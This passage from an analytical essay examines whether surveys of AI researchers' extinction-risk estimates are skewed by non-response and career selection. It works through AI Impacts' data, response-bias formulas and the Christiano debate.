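Grace's central argument avoids this difficulty by looking at people who had little reason to care. The team asked every respondent how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3 percent chose the top option, "a great deal", which the questionnaire explained as a particular interest. Another 621 people, a little under a quarter of respondents, chose "very little" or "a little", meaning that the topic had come up in a few conversations at most. Their median on the extinction questions was 5 percent, the same as for the entire sample.

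Grace reasons that someone who has barely thought about a topic is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of that topic. Such people also probably hadn't heard of AI Impacts or its earlier surveys. They may have answered for the money, out of politeness, or because they were curious about progress in AI.

The survey's data rule out the simplest version of the critics' story, in which AI safety enthusiasts produced the 5 percent median. Grace concedes that safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take part, and several people even wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. But a safety researcher would almost certainly tick "a great deal", and only 10.3 percent of respondents did. Even if all of them were safety researchers who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least 5 percent, and the team removed them all, 53 percent of the remaining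 respondents would still have given at least 5 percent, and the median would be unchanged.

The mean is much less protected than the median. Grace and colleagues report a mean of 16.2 percent for the general extinction question in 2023. If the enthusiasts' mean were 40 percent (an invented figure), everyone else's would be 13.5 percent. The argument about the low-thought group concerns only the median, so it cannot support a scale estimate that uses the mean.

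It also leaves room for selection on something broader than an interest in AI risk. Imagine 1,000 invitees who have hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines. Of these, 400 are uneasy about new technology in general and would answer 5 percent, while 600 are at ease with it and would answer 1 percent. The median of all 1,000 is 1 percent. If 20 percent of the uneasy people and 10 percent of the others take the survey, there are 80 answers of 5 percent and 60 of 1 percent, and the median becomes 5 percent, even though every respondent truthfully reports having thought only "a little" about the subject. It is less obvious why uneasy people would be so much more willing to take a paid survey about progress in AI, but the low-thought group's answers can't show whether they were, because that group went through the same selection as everyone else.

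Respondents may also write 5 percent simply to mean "unlikely, but I can't exclude it". In that case the low-thought group would have a median of 5 percent whether or not worried people were over-represented, and the agreement between the groups would not be evidence about selection. Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the 2022 study with superforecasters, found signs that such answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. When they gave college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the estimates of existential risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million.

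Grace doubts that this explains her results. A person who thinks the probability is 0.0001 percent but feels they must enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10 percent or far more, and it would be strange if those answers stood for tiny probabilities too. As far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once. These are good reasons to think that most people who wrote 5 percent did not mean practically zero, but people without a settled view may still have chosen 5 percent over 2 percent only because it is a familiar round number.

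People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a higher median on the extinction questions, 9 percent. Grace and colleagues note that thought may improve people's predictions, but that worried people may also think about the subject more. They also report that 71 percent of this group gave "extremely bad" outcomes a chance of more than 10 percent, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought less. The 71 percent conflicts with another table in the same paper, where the median for people who had thought more is 5 percent, because no more than half of a group can be above its median. Until the team resolves this, the medians are safer to use.

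### The people who declined

In 2024 the team added a link through which invitees could quickly explain why they did not want to take the survey. Only 12 people used it, although the invitation went to almost 20,000 addresses. Two of the 12 gave reasons connected with their opinions, among other motives, so Thomas Dietterich was not the only person to refuse on such grounds. The two expected such research to lead to calls to slow down AI progress and to attention to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems", and they wanted to prevent that.

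AI Impacts' FAQ treats this as a hint that perhaps 10 percent of non-respondents stay away because of their views. Grace considers that figure unlikely and says that even if it were right, the effect would be small. The 2023 numbers support her on the size of the effect, provided that respondents are representative of everyone who did not stay away for this reason. Since 85 percent of the people contacted did not respond, 10 percent of non-respondents would be 8.5 percent of everyone contacted. If they all gave estimates below 5 percent, the share of people who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5 percent chance would fall from 58 to 53 percent, and the median would not change. But if 2 in 12 non-respondents stayed away because of their views, the share would fall to 49.6 percent and the median would drop just below 5 percent.

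Twelve answers are too few to distinguish between these cases. Even if the 12 were a random sample of non-respondents, the true proportion could be anywhere between about 5 and 45 percent. They were not a random sample, since they cared enough to click a link and explain themselves. Grace also points out that "I don't have time" is hard to interpret, because someone who says it might have found time if the subject had worried them more.

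The 2024 median of 10 percent is much easier to shift. Only 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent that year, so adding two people with lower estimates for every 100 respondents would bring the median below 10 percent. In 2023, it would have taken about 16 such people per 100 to bring the median for "extremely bad" outcomes below 5 percent.

### What the authors concede

Grace lists inconsistency as a serious weakness of the surveys. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but it did not reach 50 percent for every occupation until 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. This gap would remain even if every invitee had responded. It suggests that the surveys measure rough impressions, so a response bias of one or two points may matter less than how a question is worded.

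She also concedes that non-response bias is hard to eliminate and that her team could do more to measure it. She suggests paying some invitees much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If the team chose them at random and, say, 40 percent answered instead of 15 percent, the additional respondents would mostly be people who normally ignore the survey. A lower median in the better-paid group would be direct evidence that worried people are over-represented in the ordinary results.

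The 2023 pilot came close to such a test. The team offered about 1,000 people $50 and another 1,000 nothing, and the paid group responded more often. Comparing the two groups' answers could have shown whether the people attracted by the money were less worried. But the team later offered the reward to the unpaid group too, so only the answers that arrived before that offer would be usable, and there may be too few of them to reveal a modest difference. The appendix on participation bias does not compare the two groups, nor does it compare people who answered the first email with people who needed several reminders.

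## The view that selection also lowers estimates or favours the better informed

Some published averages could also be too low, because some worried people may avoid jobs that involve building AI and others may understate their fears in public. A separate argument is that people who work on AI risk give higher estimates than everyone else partly because they know more about it. The two claims are independent, since if worried people avoid machine learning, the average among machine learning researchers is too low whether or not risk specialists have any special insight.

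### Worried people who stay out of AI research

A student who thinks that advanced AI may kill everyone has a reason not to help build it. AI Impacts surveys conference authors, who may therefore be more optimistic than the people who could have become authors but chose other work.

In the earlier example of 1,000 machine learning graduates, 200 worried people gave 20 percent and 800 unworried ones gave 2 percent, for an average of 5.6 percent. If 10 percent of the unworried graduates but only 5 percent of the worried ones go on to build AI, the field gains 80 unworried people and 10 worried ones, and their average is 4.0 percent. If a survey team then invites all 90, and the worried ones are twice as likely to answer, the average among respondents is 5.6 percent again. Each step multiplies the ratio of worried to unworried people:

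w′/u′ = (w/u) × e × r

Here w/u is the ratio among the graduates, w′/u′ is the ratio among the respondents, e is how likely worried graduates are to enter the field relative to unworried ones, and r is the response ratio. In the example e is 1/2 and r is 2, so they cancel.

Nobody has measured e, and it could be above 1, because some people go into AI research to make AI safer. Palisade Research interviewed laboratory staff who had reacted to the danger in different ways. SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risks, while Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight.

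The evidence that AI researchers are unusually optimistic is indirect. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods for predicting when AI will match people across most tasks, expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. But a researcher who expects AI to become very powerful is optimistic in that sense, and may fear AI more for the same reason.

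In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of American adults, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Such a gap could arise if pessimists avoid the field, if people become more optimistic after they join it, or if experts know more about the technology than the public does.

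In the 2023 round of AI Impacts' survey, Grace and colleagues found that 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of these optimists still gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Since 58 percent of all respondents gave at least 5 percent, about 79 percent of the non-optimists must have too. If the optimists' share had been 50 percent instead of 68, the overall share giving at least 5 percent would have been only modestly higher, at about 63 percent. Part of the difference between the two groups is built into the question, because respondents who assign more probability to good outcomes have less left for bad ones.

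### Forecasters who leave

Similar selection might explain why the superforecasters' median in the 2022 study was so far below the AI experts' 3 percent. A forecaster who concludes that the risk is well above 1 percent may stop predicting elections and wars and start working on AI safety. A later study would count that person as an AI expert, and the average of the remaining forecasters would be lower.

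Closing the gap would require a very large number of departures. Suppose that 22 of the 88 superforecasters gave at least 3 percent (22 is an invented figure). For the median of the original group to reach 3 percent, about 44 more people with estimates that high must have left, a third of an original group of 132. Superforecasters who take jobs in AI safety can keep forecasting, since it is often a sideline, and they keep the record that earned them the title.

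A few departures could still lower the mean. If 90 forecasters say 0.4 percent and 10 say 10 percent, the mean is 1.4 percent. If five of those who say 10 percent leave, the mean falls to 0.9 percent, while the median stays at 0.4 percent. People who make this argument give no count of such departures, so for now the effect is only a possibility.

### Researchers at the frontier companies

AI Impacts' 2024 round probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, which build the most advanced AI, as the team acknowledges. Other samples have the same gap. Saeri and colleagues list a type of employer for 227 members of their risk panel, and only 9 worked at a frontier company.

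Their absence lowers the average only if they are more worried than the people who answered. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. This is one employee's impression and may not hold at other companies. In the same article, Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, is quoted as writing that the stakes are well understood at Anthropic but that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized" them.

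Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) compared laboratory and academic views more systematically in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers, including seven at frontier companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. They asked whether AI systems will automate AI research, and whether this could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last did.

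Most of the current laboratory researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The participants who showed little concern about this prospect were mostly academics, though one researcher at a frontier company also expected the change to be gradual and easy to observe.

The participants disagreed about the cause of the divide. One former laboratory researcher said that staff had seen for themselves how fast AI improved and how often arguments about its limits turned out to be false. Other laboratory researchers said that "deep believers" often move to the laboratories from academia, which would make their views a cause of their employment as well as a result. Academics may also keep quiet to protect their reputations. One doctoral student said that anyone who raises these ideas at a university risks being "derided for being a bit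 of a crackpot". More sceptical participants pointed out that companies dependent on investors have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do.

These interviews are weak evidence about catastrophe probabilities, partly because someone can expect AI to automate research without expecting it to kill anyone. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues found ten of those 25 through recommendations and contacts from a training programme for AI safety research. Field alone developed the categories for the answers, and the team used Anthropic's model Claude to sort participants into some of them.

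The Forecasting Research Institute could make a better comparison using its monthly survey panel. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel includes key technical staff at frontier AI companies as well as highly cited scientists, economists and policy experts.

Even a large difference between the answers of frontier company staff and those of other researchers would barely change the average in AI Impacts' survey, because these companies probably employ only a small share of authors at the six venues. Suppose their staff should have made up 5 percent of the 2024 respondents, but none took part, and their mean answer would have been 30 percent. Including them would raise the mean for the general question from 18.3 to 18.9 percent. Their absence matters much more to someone who thinks they are better informed than other researchers and would therefore give their answers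 extra weight.

### What people say in public

Some people who work on AI risk suspect that named estimates run lower than anonymous ones. A scientist who calls a disaster likely sounds more alarmist than one who calls it unlikely but worth preventing. Some may also fear causing a panic or being blamed for one. After two conversations with people likely to be put off by high numbers, one researcher noticed having given lower probabilities than usual that very advanced AI would arrive within ten years.

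An anonymous 2021 survey seemed to support the suspicion. The organiser asked people who research long-term questions about AI how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The 44 respondents gave a mean of 40 percent and a median of 30 percent, higher than most of the roughly 15 earlier estimates that one reader compared with them. But three of those earlier estimates also came from anonymous surveys, and all three were lower.

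In a second survey that year, 75 people from an overlapping population answered a similar question that also covered deliberate misuse. Their mean estimate was 23 percent and their median was 10 percent. The difference from the first survey may come from who answered. In the first, 5 of the 27 people who named an employer worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff gave a mean of 80 percent, compared with 1 of 43 in the second. The second survey also offered fourteen possible answers below 10 percent and only two above 90, which may have drawn people towards low answers. Because the two anonymous surveys differed this much, comparing anonymous estimates with named ones cannot isolate the effect of anonymity.

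Coxon was more direct when he resigned from Anthropic. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear in private. He was in a position to know because he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model.

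However, Coxon named nobody and gave no figures, and he was trying to persuade the public of a danger over which he had just resigned. Private fear also does not imply a higher private estimate, since an executive who says 10 percent in an interview may be frightened by that same 10 percent. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that insiders do believe AI could kill everyone, but this does not confirm that they hide that belief. Hubinger published his own estimate while employed at Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly given a range of 10 to 25 percent for a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Their private figures may be higher, but outsiders cannot check.

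A company may publicly play down the danger of AI to avoid regulation, or play it up to make its product seem powerful. SMARTmania reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, discussing marketing with Palisade's interviewers, said people should be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her. Speakers could also understate the danger even if journalists prefer to quote people who give alarming figures.

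### Whether selection tracks knowledge

People who have worked on AI risk for years have usually read the main arguments, heard the objections and had time to change their minds. Most AI researchers have not, since only about a tenth of AI Impacts' 2023 respondents reported a particular interest in the subject. People ask a bridge engineer whether a bridge is safe, even though an interest in bridges probably led the engineer to the job. On this view, giving every AI researcher's estimate equal weight throws away information, and specialists' estimates should count for more.

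The weighting can make a large difference. Before a summit on existential security in February 2026, 59 attendees, mostly leaders and prominent thinkers in the field, gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median among AI Impacts' 2024 respondents was 10 percent. Someone who gave the two medians equal weight would arrive at 17.5 percent.

One weakness of the comparison with engineers is that engineers learn from bridge collapses, whereas nobody has yet observed an AI catastrophe of this kind. Years of study may improve a specialist's arguments without making the resulting probability more accurate.

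Time spent on the subject is also a poor measure of knowledge, because interested people spend more of it. In 2023, the respondents who had thought most about the subject gave a median of 9 percent on the extinction questions, 4 points above those who had thought little. In simplified form, the gap is

D = K + L

where D is the 4-point difference, K is the part that comes from what people learned, and L is the part that comes from the worry that made them start reading. If K is 4 and L is 0, the others should move towards 9 percent. If K is 0 and L is 4, the extra thought is no reason to move at all. Both cases produce the same survey results, and counting the hours more precisely would not separate them.

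When people leave the field, it becomes harder to judge whether specialists are better informed, because those who stay for ten years are mostly people the arguments convinced. Their colleagues also share their views, and their careers depend on the risk being real. Defenders reply that most specialists could earn more elsewhere, and that developers have an equally obvious motive to believe the risk is small.

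The argument from time spent would also apply to other dangers. Specialists in pandemics, nuclear war and climate change probably worry more about their own subjects than outsiders do, so a reader who defers to AI specialists should be ready to raise estimates of those dangers too.

Forecasting records offer another way to decide whom to trust, and they favour the superforecasters, whose estimates are far lower than the specialists'. Defenders of specialists answer that people who predict that nothing unusual will happen score well on short-term questions. If a disaster has a 2 percent chance of occurring each year, there is a 67 percent chance (0.98²⁰) that it will not occur in 20 years. When it does not occur, a forecaster who said 0 percent every year will have a better record on that question than one who correctly said 2 percent. This advantage disappears over many unrelated questions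 about rare events, because some of the events occur, but few forecasters have such records on technological catastrophes.

A direct test, such as Severin Field's survey of experts' familiarity with safety concepts, is a better measure of knowledge than hours spent on the subject, although worried people may also learn more of the concepts.

### What each claim predicts

If worried people avoid building AI, those who considered a career in machine learning and decided against it should give higher estimates than those who entered the field. People who leave frontier companies should also be more worried than the colleagues who stay. The interviews by Field and colleagues do not clearly support this, since the four former employees had mixed views on whether the path to automated AI research is clear. If worried forecasters leave for safety work, those who drop out of forecasting tournaments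 should have given higher estimates in their last round than those who remain.

If people understate their fears in public, they should give higher probabilities when nobody can identify them. An organiser could test this by telling a random half of respondents that their names will appear beside their answers. A low response rate would not spoil the comparison, as long as people learn their group only after agreeing to take part and few then withdraw.

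If specialists give higher estimates because they know more, they should forecast AI questions that resolve within a year or two more accurately than other researchers, and they should agree more as they learn. The first 2021 survey fits the second prediction badly. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a mean of 80 percent and staff at OpenAI about 21 percent, although the organiser had tried to invite only people who worked on long-term AI questions. Only a few people from each organisation answered, but knowledge that both groups shared cannot explain a fourfold difference.

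A stronger test would use people who did not choose the subject. Suppose researchers were picked at random and paid to study AI risk for several months. If their estimates moved close to the specialists', that would support giving specialists more weight, provided that their teachers presented both sides. If they read the same material and kept their original estimates, the specialists' higher figures would more likely reflect the worry that brought them into the field.

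## How large survey response bias could be

Katja Grace's checks on her own survey make a large response bias seem less likely, but they can't measure it, because nobody knows how the people who ignored her email would have answered. We can still work out how different their answers would have to be for the published figures to be badly wrong, and then judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

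### Bias in an average

The bias in an average is the non-response rate multiplied by the gap between respondents and non-respondents:

bias = (1 − R) × (A − N)

In AI Impacts' 2024 round, 10 percent of those invited responded, and their average answer to the general extinction question was 18.3 percent. Suppose the non-respondents would have averaged 9 percent. The average across everyone invited would then be 9.9 percent, and the bias would be 8.4 points (the 0.9 who didn't respond × the 9.3-point gap between the two groups).

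At such a low response rate, the overall average is close to N, the nonrespondents' average. The published 18.3 percent contributes only 1.8 points, and the 90 percent of invitees who did not respond account for the rest. If all of them had answered 0, the overall average would have been 1.8 percent, and if all of them had answered 100, it would have been 91.8 percent. Inviting ten times as many people at the same response rate would make the published average more precise but would not change the bias.

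Survey researchers also write the bias in terms of response propensity, which is each invited person's chance of answering:

bias = Cov(x, q) / q̄

Here x is a person's answer, q is their response propensity, and q̄ is the average propensity. The covariance, Cov(x, q), is the average of the product xq minus the product of the averages of x and q. In the earlier example of 1,000 invitees, 400 worried people had x = 20 percent and q = 0.2, while 600 unworried people had x = 2 percent and q = 0.1. The average of xq is 1.72, the product of the averages is 9.2 × 0.14, or 1.29, and the covariance is 0.43. Dividing by 0.14 gives 3.1 points, the same bias as before. If everyone had the same chance of answering, the covariance and the bias would both be zero, even at a response rate of 1 percent.

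A third version replaces each person's chance of answering with the plain fact of whether they answered:

bias = c × √((1 − R)/R) × σ

Here c is the correlation between people's answers and whether they responded, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers, a measure of their spread. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found a standard deviation of 23 points among respondents to the general extinction question. With that spread and a response rate of 10 percent, a correlation of only 0.12 produces a bias of 8.3 points, about the same as in the example where N was 9 percent. At a response rate of 60 percent, the same correlation produces a bias of 2.3 points. A correlation of 0.12 is weak, with opinions accounting for about 1.4 percent of the variation in who responds. This is the best argument for worrying about low response rates, because when few people answer, even a slight tendency for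 worried people to respond more often can distort the mean a great deal.

### From a response ratio to a corrected share

Journalists mostly quote medians and shares from AI Impacts' surveys, such as the 51 percent of respondents who gave at least 10 percent in 2024. To correct a share, let k be the response ratio, t the share of everyone invited who is worried, and s the share of respondents who are worried. "Worried" can mean giving at least 10 percent or any other cut-off. For every kt worried people who answer, 1 − t unworried people do, so s = kt / (kt + 1 − t). Solving for t gives

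t = s / (s + k(1 − s))

If s is 51 percent and k is 2, t is 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.98), or 34 percent. The table shows the formula applied to two published results, along with a corrected mean.

| Response ratio (k) | Gave at least 10% on extinction, 2024 | Gave at least 5% to "extremely bad" outcomes, 2023 | Mean on extinction, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 51% | 58% | 18.2% |
| 1.5 | 41% | 48% | 15.2% |
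| 2 | 34% | 41% | 13.2% |
| 3 | 26% | 31% | 10.7% |
| 9.4 | 10% | 13% | 6.0% |

The published figures do not include an average for respondents who gave less than 10 percent, so the column of means is calculated using an assumed average of 3 percent for them. This implies that the other respondents averaged 32.8 percent. Under this assumption, the example in which non-respondents averaged 9 percent corresponds to a response ratio of about 3.5.

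The medians are much more sensitive to response bias than the shares. In 2023, 57.8 percent of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5 percent. If people who would give at least 5 percent were 1.4 times as likely to respond as those who would give less, the true median would be below 5 percent. For the 2024 median of 10 percent, a ratio of 1.05 is enough to bring it below 10, possibly to 5, but bringing it near zero would take a larger ratio. Grace (2022) reported in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that a quarter of that year's respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of 0. For the true median to be 0, people who would give any higher figure must have been at least three times as likely to respond as those who would give 0.

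The claim that a substantial minority of AI researchers see a serious risk is harder to overturn. Even if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as others, about a quarter of those invited in 2024 would give extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance. For that share to be only one in ten, worried researchers would have to be more than nine times as likely to answer.

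The formula for t does not include the response rate, so a survey that 60 percent of people answer is exactly as biased as one that 10 percent answer if k and t are the same in both. A high response rate helps by limiting how large k can be. If 60 percent of invitees had responded in 2024 and 51 percent of them had been worried, worried respondents would have made up 30.6 percent of everyone invited. The true share could not be lower than that, so k could not exceed 2.4. At a response rate of 10 percent, worried respondents would have made up only 5.1 percent, and k could have been as high as 19.

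Without any assumption about k, the true 2024 share could be anywhere from about 5 to 95 percent, a slightly wider range than 2023's 7 to 92 percent. Under the modest assumption that neither worried nor unworried people are more than twice as likely to answer as the other group, the true share is between 34 and 68 percent. If neither group is more than 1.5 times as likely, it is between 41 and 61 percent.

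A single ratio is a simplification, since people who put the risk at 60 percent may be more likely to answer than people who put it at 10 percent. According to Portfolio, 26 percent of the 2024 respondents put the risk at 25 percent or more, which leaves another 25 percent who put it between 10 and 25 percent. If the first group is twice as likely to answer as people below 10 percent, and the second group 1.5 times as likely, then dividing each group's share by its ratio and rescaling gives 17 percent at 25 or above, 21 percent between 10 and 25, and 62 percent below 10. The share giving at least 10 percent is then 38 percent, between the table's figures for ratios of 1.5 and 2, but the share giving at least 25 percent falls by more than a third, from 26 to 17 percent.

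### Christiano's exchange with a critic

Paul Christiano and a critic who posts as "lilly" debated the size of the bias in January 2024, in the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. The critic thought the 15 percent response rate made the survey weak evidence, especially on such a contentious subject. About 40 percent of respondents had given a probability of at least 10 percent. Christiano calculated that if these worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the others, their true share would be about 20 percent (18 percent by exact calculation). He considered that a significant revision, though probably comparable to the survey's other sources of error.

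He also thought a ratio of 3 implausibly large, because the invitation presented the survey as one about progress in AI and he saw no obvious mechanism that would keep unworried people away. Suppose worried and unworried people would be equally willing to answer, except that some unworried people guess the subject and refuse because of it. If a fraction f of the otherwise willing unworried people refuse, the response ratio is 1 / (1 − f). A ratio of 1.5 requires a third of them to refuse, a ratio of 2 requires half, and a ratio of 3 requires two thirds. Bringing the 2023 median below 5 percent would require 27 percent to refuse. That seems high, because they would have to recognise an email about "the future of AI progress" as a survey about extinction and mind enough to turn down $50.

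Worried people may also be more eager to answer, so refusals by unworried people need not account for all of the bias. If 10 percent of the unworried people who would answer a survey on a neutral subject refuse this one, and worried people are 1.25 times as likely to answer it as a neutral one, the response rate of worried people relative to unworried people rises by a factor of 1.25 / 0.9, or about 1.4, which is enough to move the 2023 median.

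Christiano's second reason was that opinions rarely have such large effects on behaviour. A ratio of 2, he wrote, would imply "a very serious piranha problem". Statisticians use this name for the problem that one outcome cannot have many large, independent causes, because they would swamp one another like piranhas in a small tank. Whether someone answers a survey also depends on how full their inbox is, whether they need the money, how senior they are and what sort of day they are having, which leaves less room for a large effect from their views on AI extinction.

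This argument is weaker for a survey that few people answer. With a response rate of 10 percent and 51 percent of respondents worried, a ratio of 2 amounts to a correlation of only about 0.12 between being worried and responding, and a ratio of 3 to about 0.19. Correlations that small are common in research on human behaviour, so the usual size of correlations does not rule out a ratio of 2, and the lack of a mechanism is the better objection.

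The largest differences in response rate that Grace's team had measured were between groups such as academics and industry researchers, or junior and senior authors, with a ratio of about 1.5. Christiano expected any effect of opinion to be around that size or smaller, so that a reported 40 percent "might really be 30% or 50%". The formula gives 31 percent if worried people were 1.5 times as likely to answer as unworried people, and 50 percent if the reverse was true.

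Job and seniority clearly affect whether people answer, partly because of the $50. An opinion on a subject the invitation does not mention should have less effect, so 1.5 looks more like an upper estimate than a typical one. The critic could reply that those groups do not differ in how they feel about the subject, and that strong feelings may matter more than a job title.

Christiano was also unsure of the direction of the bias. Researchers who remember news coverage of the extinction question from earlier rounds may take part because they share the worry, or because the coverage annoyed them and they want their scepticism counted. Many sceptics evidently did take part in 2023. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 44 percent said "to a large extent" and 11 percent "almost entirely". Some of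 them may have meant only that the public worries about the wrong things, but a group of mainly alarmed researchers would be unlikely to answer this way.

The critic proposed a test like the one Grace later suggested in her FAQ. AI Impacts had spent about $138,000 on payments. It could instead invite a random 4,000 people and offer each $100, which would cost less even if the response rate doubled to 30 percent. Christiano agreed that this would be a good way to measure the bias. Grace answered that an earlier trial of $100 payments had, if anything, lowered the response rate. The critic found that hard to believe and asked whether the difference was statistically significant.

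The test could detect a large bias if the larger payment reduced the response ratio. Suppose that the ratio in 2023 was 2, so that only 41 percent of all invitees would have given "extremely bad" outcomes at least 5 percent. At a response rate of 15 percent, about 21 percent of these worried people and 11 percent of the unworried ones answered. If the larger payment raised both rates by 15 points, the ratio would fall to 1.4, and the worried share of respondents would fall from 58 to 49 percent. With 1,200 answers, the margin of error on the difference between the two surveys would be between 3 and 4 points, so this fall would be easy to detect. But if the payment doubled both rates, the ratio would still be 2 and the share would not change. A fall would therefore prove that there was a bias, but an unchanged result would not rule one out.

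### Research on interest in a survey's subject

Outside AI, Robert Groves and other survey methodologists have studied how much people's interest in a subject affects whether they answer a survey about it. They assume that people weigh several features of a survey request, such as the subject, the sponsor, the payment and the time it takes. A feature has more influence if the person cares about it and the request draws attention to it. On this account, AI Impacts reduced the influence of the subject by describing it vaguely, and increased the influence of the payment by offering $50.

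In *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004) used lists of people whose interests they could guess, such as teachers and political donors. Interviewers invited them to take surveys on subjects such as schools and elections. The odds that someone agreed were about 40 percent higher when the subject matched their likely interest.

A 40 percent increase in the odds of responding would raise a response rate of 10 percent to 13.5 percent, a ratio of 1.35. This ratio is for people interested in the future of AI, who are not necessarily worried about it. Suppose that 60 percent of worried AI researchers and 40 percent of unworried ones are interested. If interested people respond at 13.5 percent and the others at 10 percent, the worried group responds at 12.1 percent and the unworried group at 11.4 percent, a ratio of only 1.06. Correcting for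 a bias of that size would leave the 2023 median at 5 percent but would be just enough to lower the 2024 median.

These experiments surveyed ordinary households and stated their topics openly. People in AI research may react more strongly to a survey about whether their work could end in disaster. *Experiments in Producing Nonresponse Bias* (Groves, Couper and colleagues, 2006) tried to create this kind of bias by varying the survey's topic, sponsor and payment, but could not do so reliably.

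Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias*, reviewed 59 studies that had information about non-respondents, for example from official records. They found that a survey's response rate was a poor guide to how biased its results were. Bias varied more between questions in the same survey than between surveys with different response rates.

Given that finding, critics cannot infer a large bias from a response rate of 15 percent, and defenders cannot infer from little bias on another question that the extinction question is sound. A survey could accurately measure when researchers expect machines to fold laundry but not how many of them fear extinction, because fear of extinction is more likely than expectations about laundry to affect who takes part.

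The best-known example of an accurate survey with a low response rate comes from *Mail Surveys for Election Forecasting?* (Visser, Krosnick and colleagues, 1996), which Grace and colleagues cite. It compared a newspaper's postal polls in Ohio with telephone polls and found that the postal polls predicted election results better, although fewer people answered them. But people who return an election poll probably also vote, so some of those who didn't respond were nonvoters, whose views didn't matter for the forecast. AI researchers who ignore a survey, by contrast, still have opinions that the survey is meant to measure.

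The evidence for the 2023 round best fits a ratio between 1 and 1.5. A ratio of 2 would require many researchers to have guessed the survey's subject and reacted strongly to it, and a ratio of 3 would require something close to a boycott. The evidence for 2024 is weaker because the response rate was lower and researchers had had another year to hear about the survey.

### Pressing the people who did not answer

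The obvious way to test for response bias is to ask non-respondents again. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried this for a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013 and published in 2016 as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They had invited 549 people in four groups, and 170 (31 percent) had answered. They suspected that people who thought human-level machine intelligence was unlikely, or a confused idea, had chosen not to respond.

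The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research since the 1960s, had given them good reason to think so by refusing to take part. He considered the questionnaire biased and any talk of imminent superintelligence misguided. Thomas Dietterich later raised a similar objection to AI Impacts' questions.

Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI and 17 from a list of the most cited AI researchers. They emailed each of them personally to urge a reply, explaining that it would help them understand the bias. Three replied. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that these three expected human-level machines later than the earlier respondents from the same groups did.

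Three answers can't show much. If two thirds of all non-respondents were sceptics, three chosen at random would include no sceptics 1 time in 27, but at most one sceptic about 1 time in 4. The three people were also not a random sample of the 28, because they were the ones who gave in and answered. Müller and Bostrom compared only the expected dates, and someone can expect powerful AI soon without thinking it dangerous, so the test has little bearing on catastrophe probabilities.

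A useful follow-up of non-respondents would have to be much larger. To estimate the share who put the probability of AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more, to within 10 percentage points, a team needs about 96 answers. If only 3 in 28 reply, it would have to follow up with about 900 people. AI Impacts invites enough researchers to do this and could pay them to reply, but at that reply rate about 800 of the 900 would still not answer.

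The four groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey also responded at very different rates. The survey was answered by 65 percent of people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, a field whose members mostly want to build such machines, compared with 29 percent of the most cited AI researchers and 10 percent of a Greek association for AI. The first rate is 2.2 times the second, so a ratio above 2 is possible when a group has organised itself around the subject and the invitation names it. Familiarity with the organisers may have contributed, and enthusiasm for building general AI is different from fear of it.

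### Other surveys of AI researchers

If other teams recruit differently and get similar answers, AI Impacts' results are less likely to come from a quirk of its recruitment. But few surveys are similar enough for a fair comparison.

The 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4 percent. AI Impacts describes the sample as 53 percent larger than that of its own 2023 survey, which implies about 4,250 respondents and roughly 100,000 invitations. Grace, who runs a competing survey, criticises O'Donovan and colleagues for choosing the population in a way that outsiders cannot follow, reporting no attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, and apparently excluding 20 percent of completed surveys. Her own 2024 round dropped 472 of 2,052 answers, or 23 percent, but the reason was clear, since the team had invited those people by mistake.

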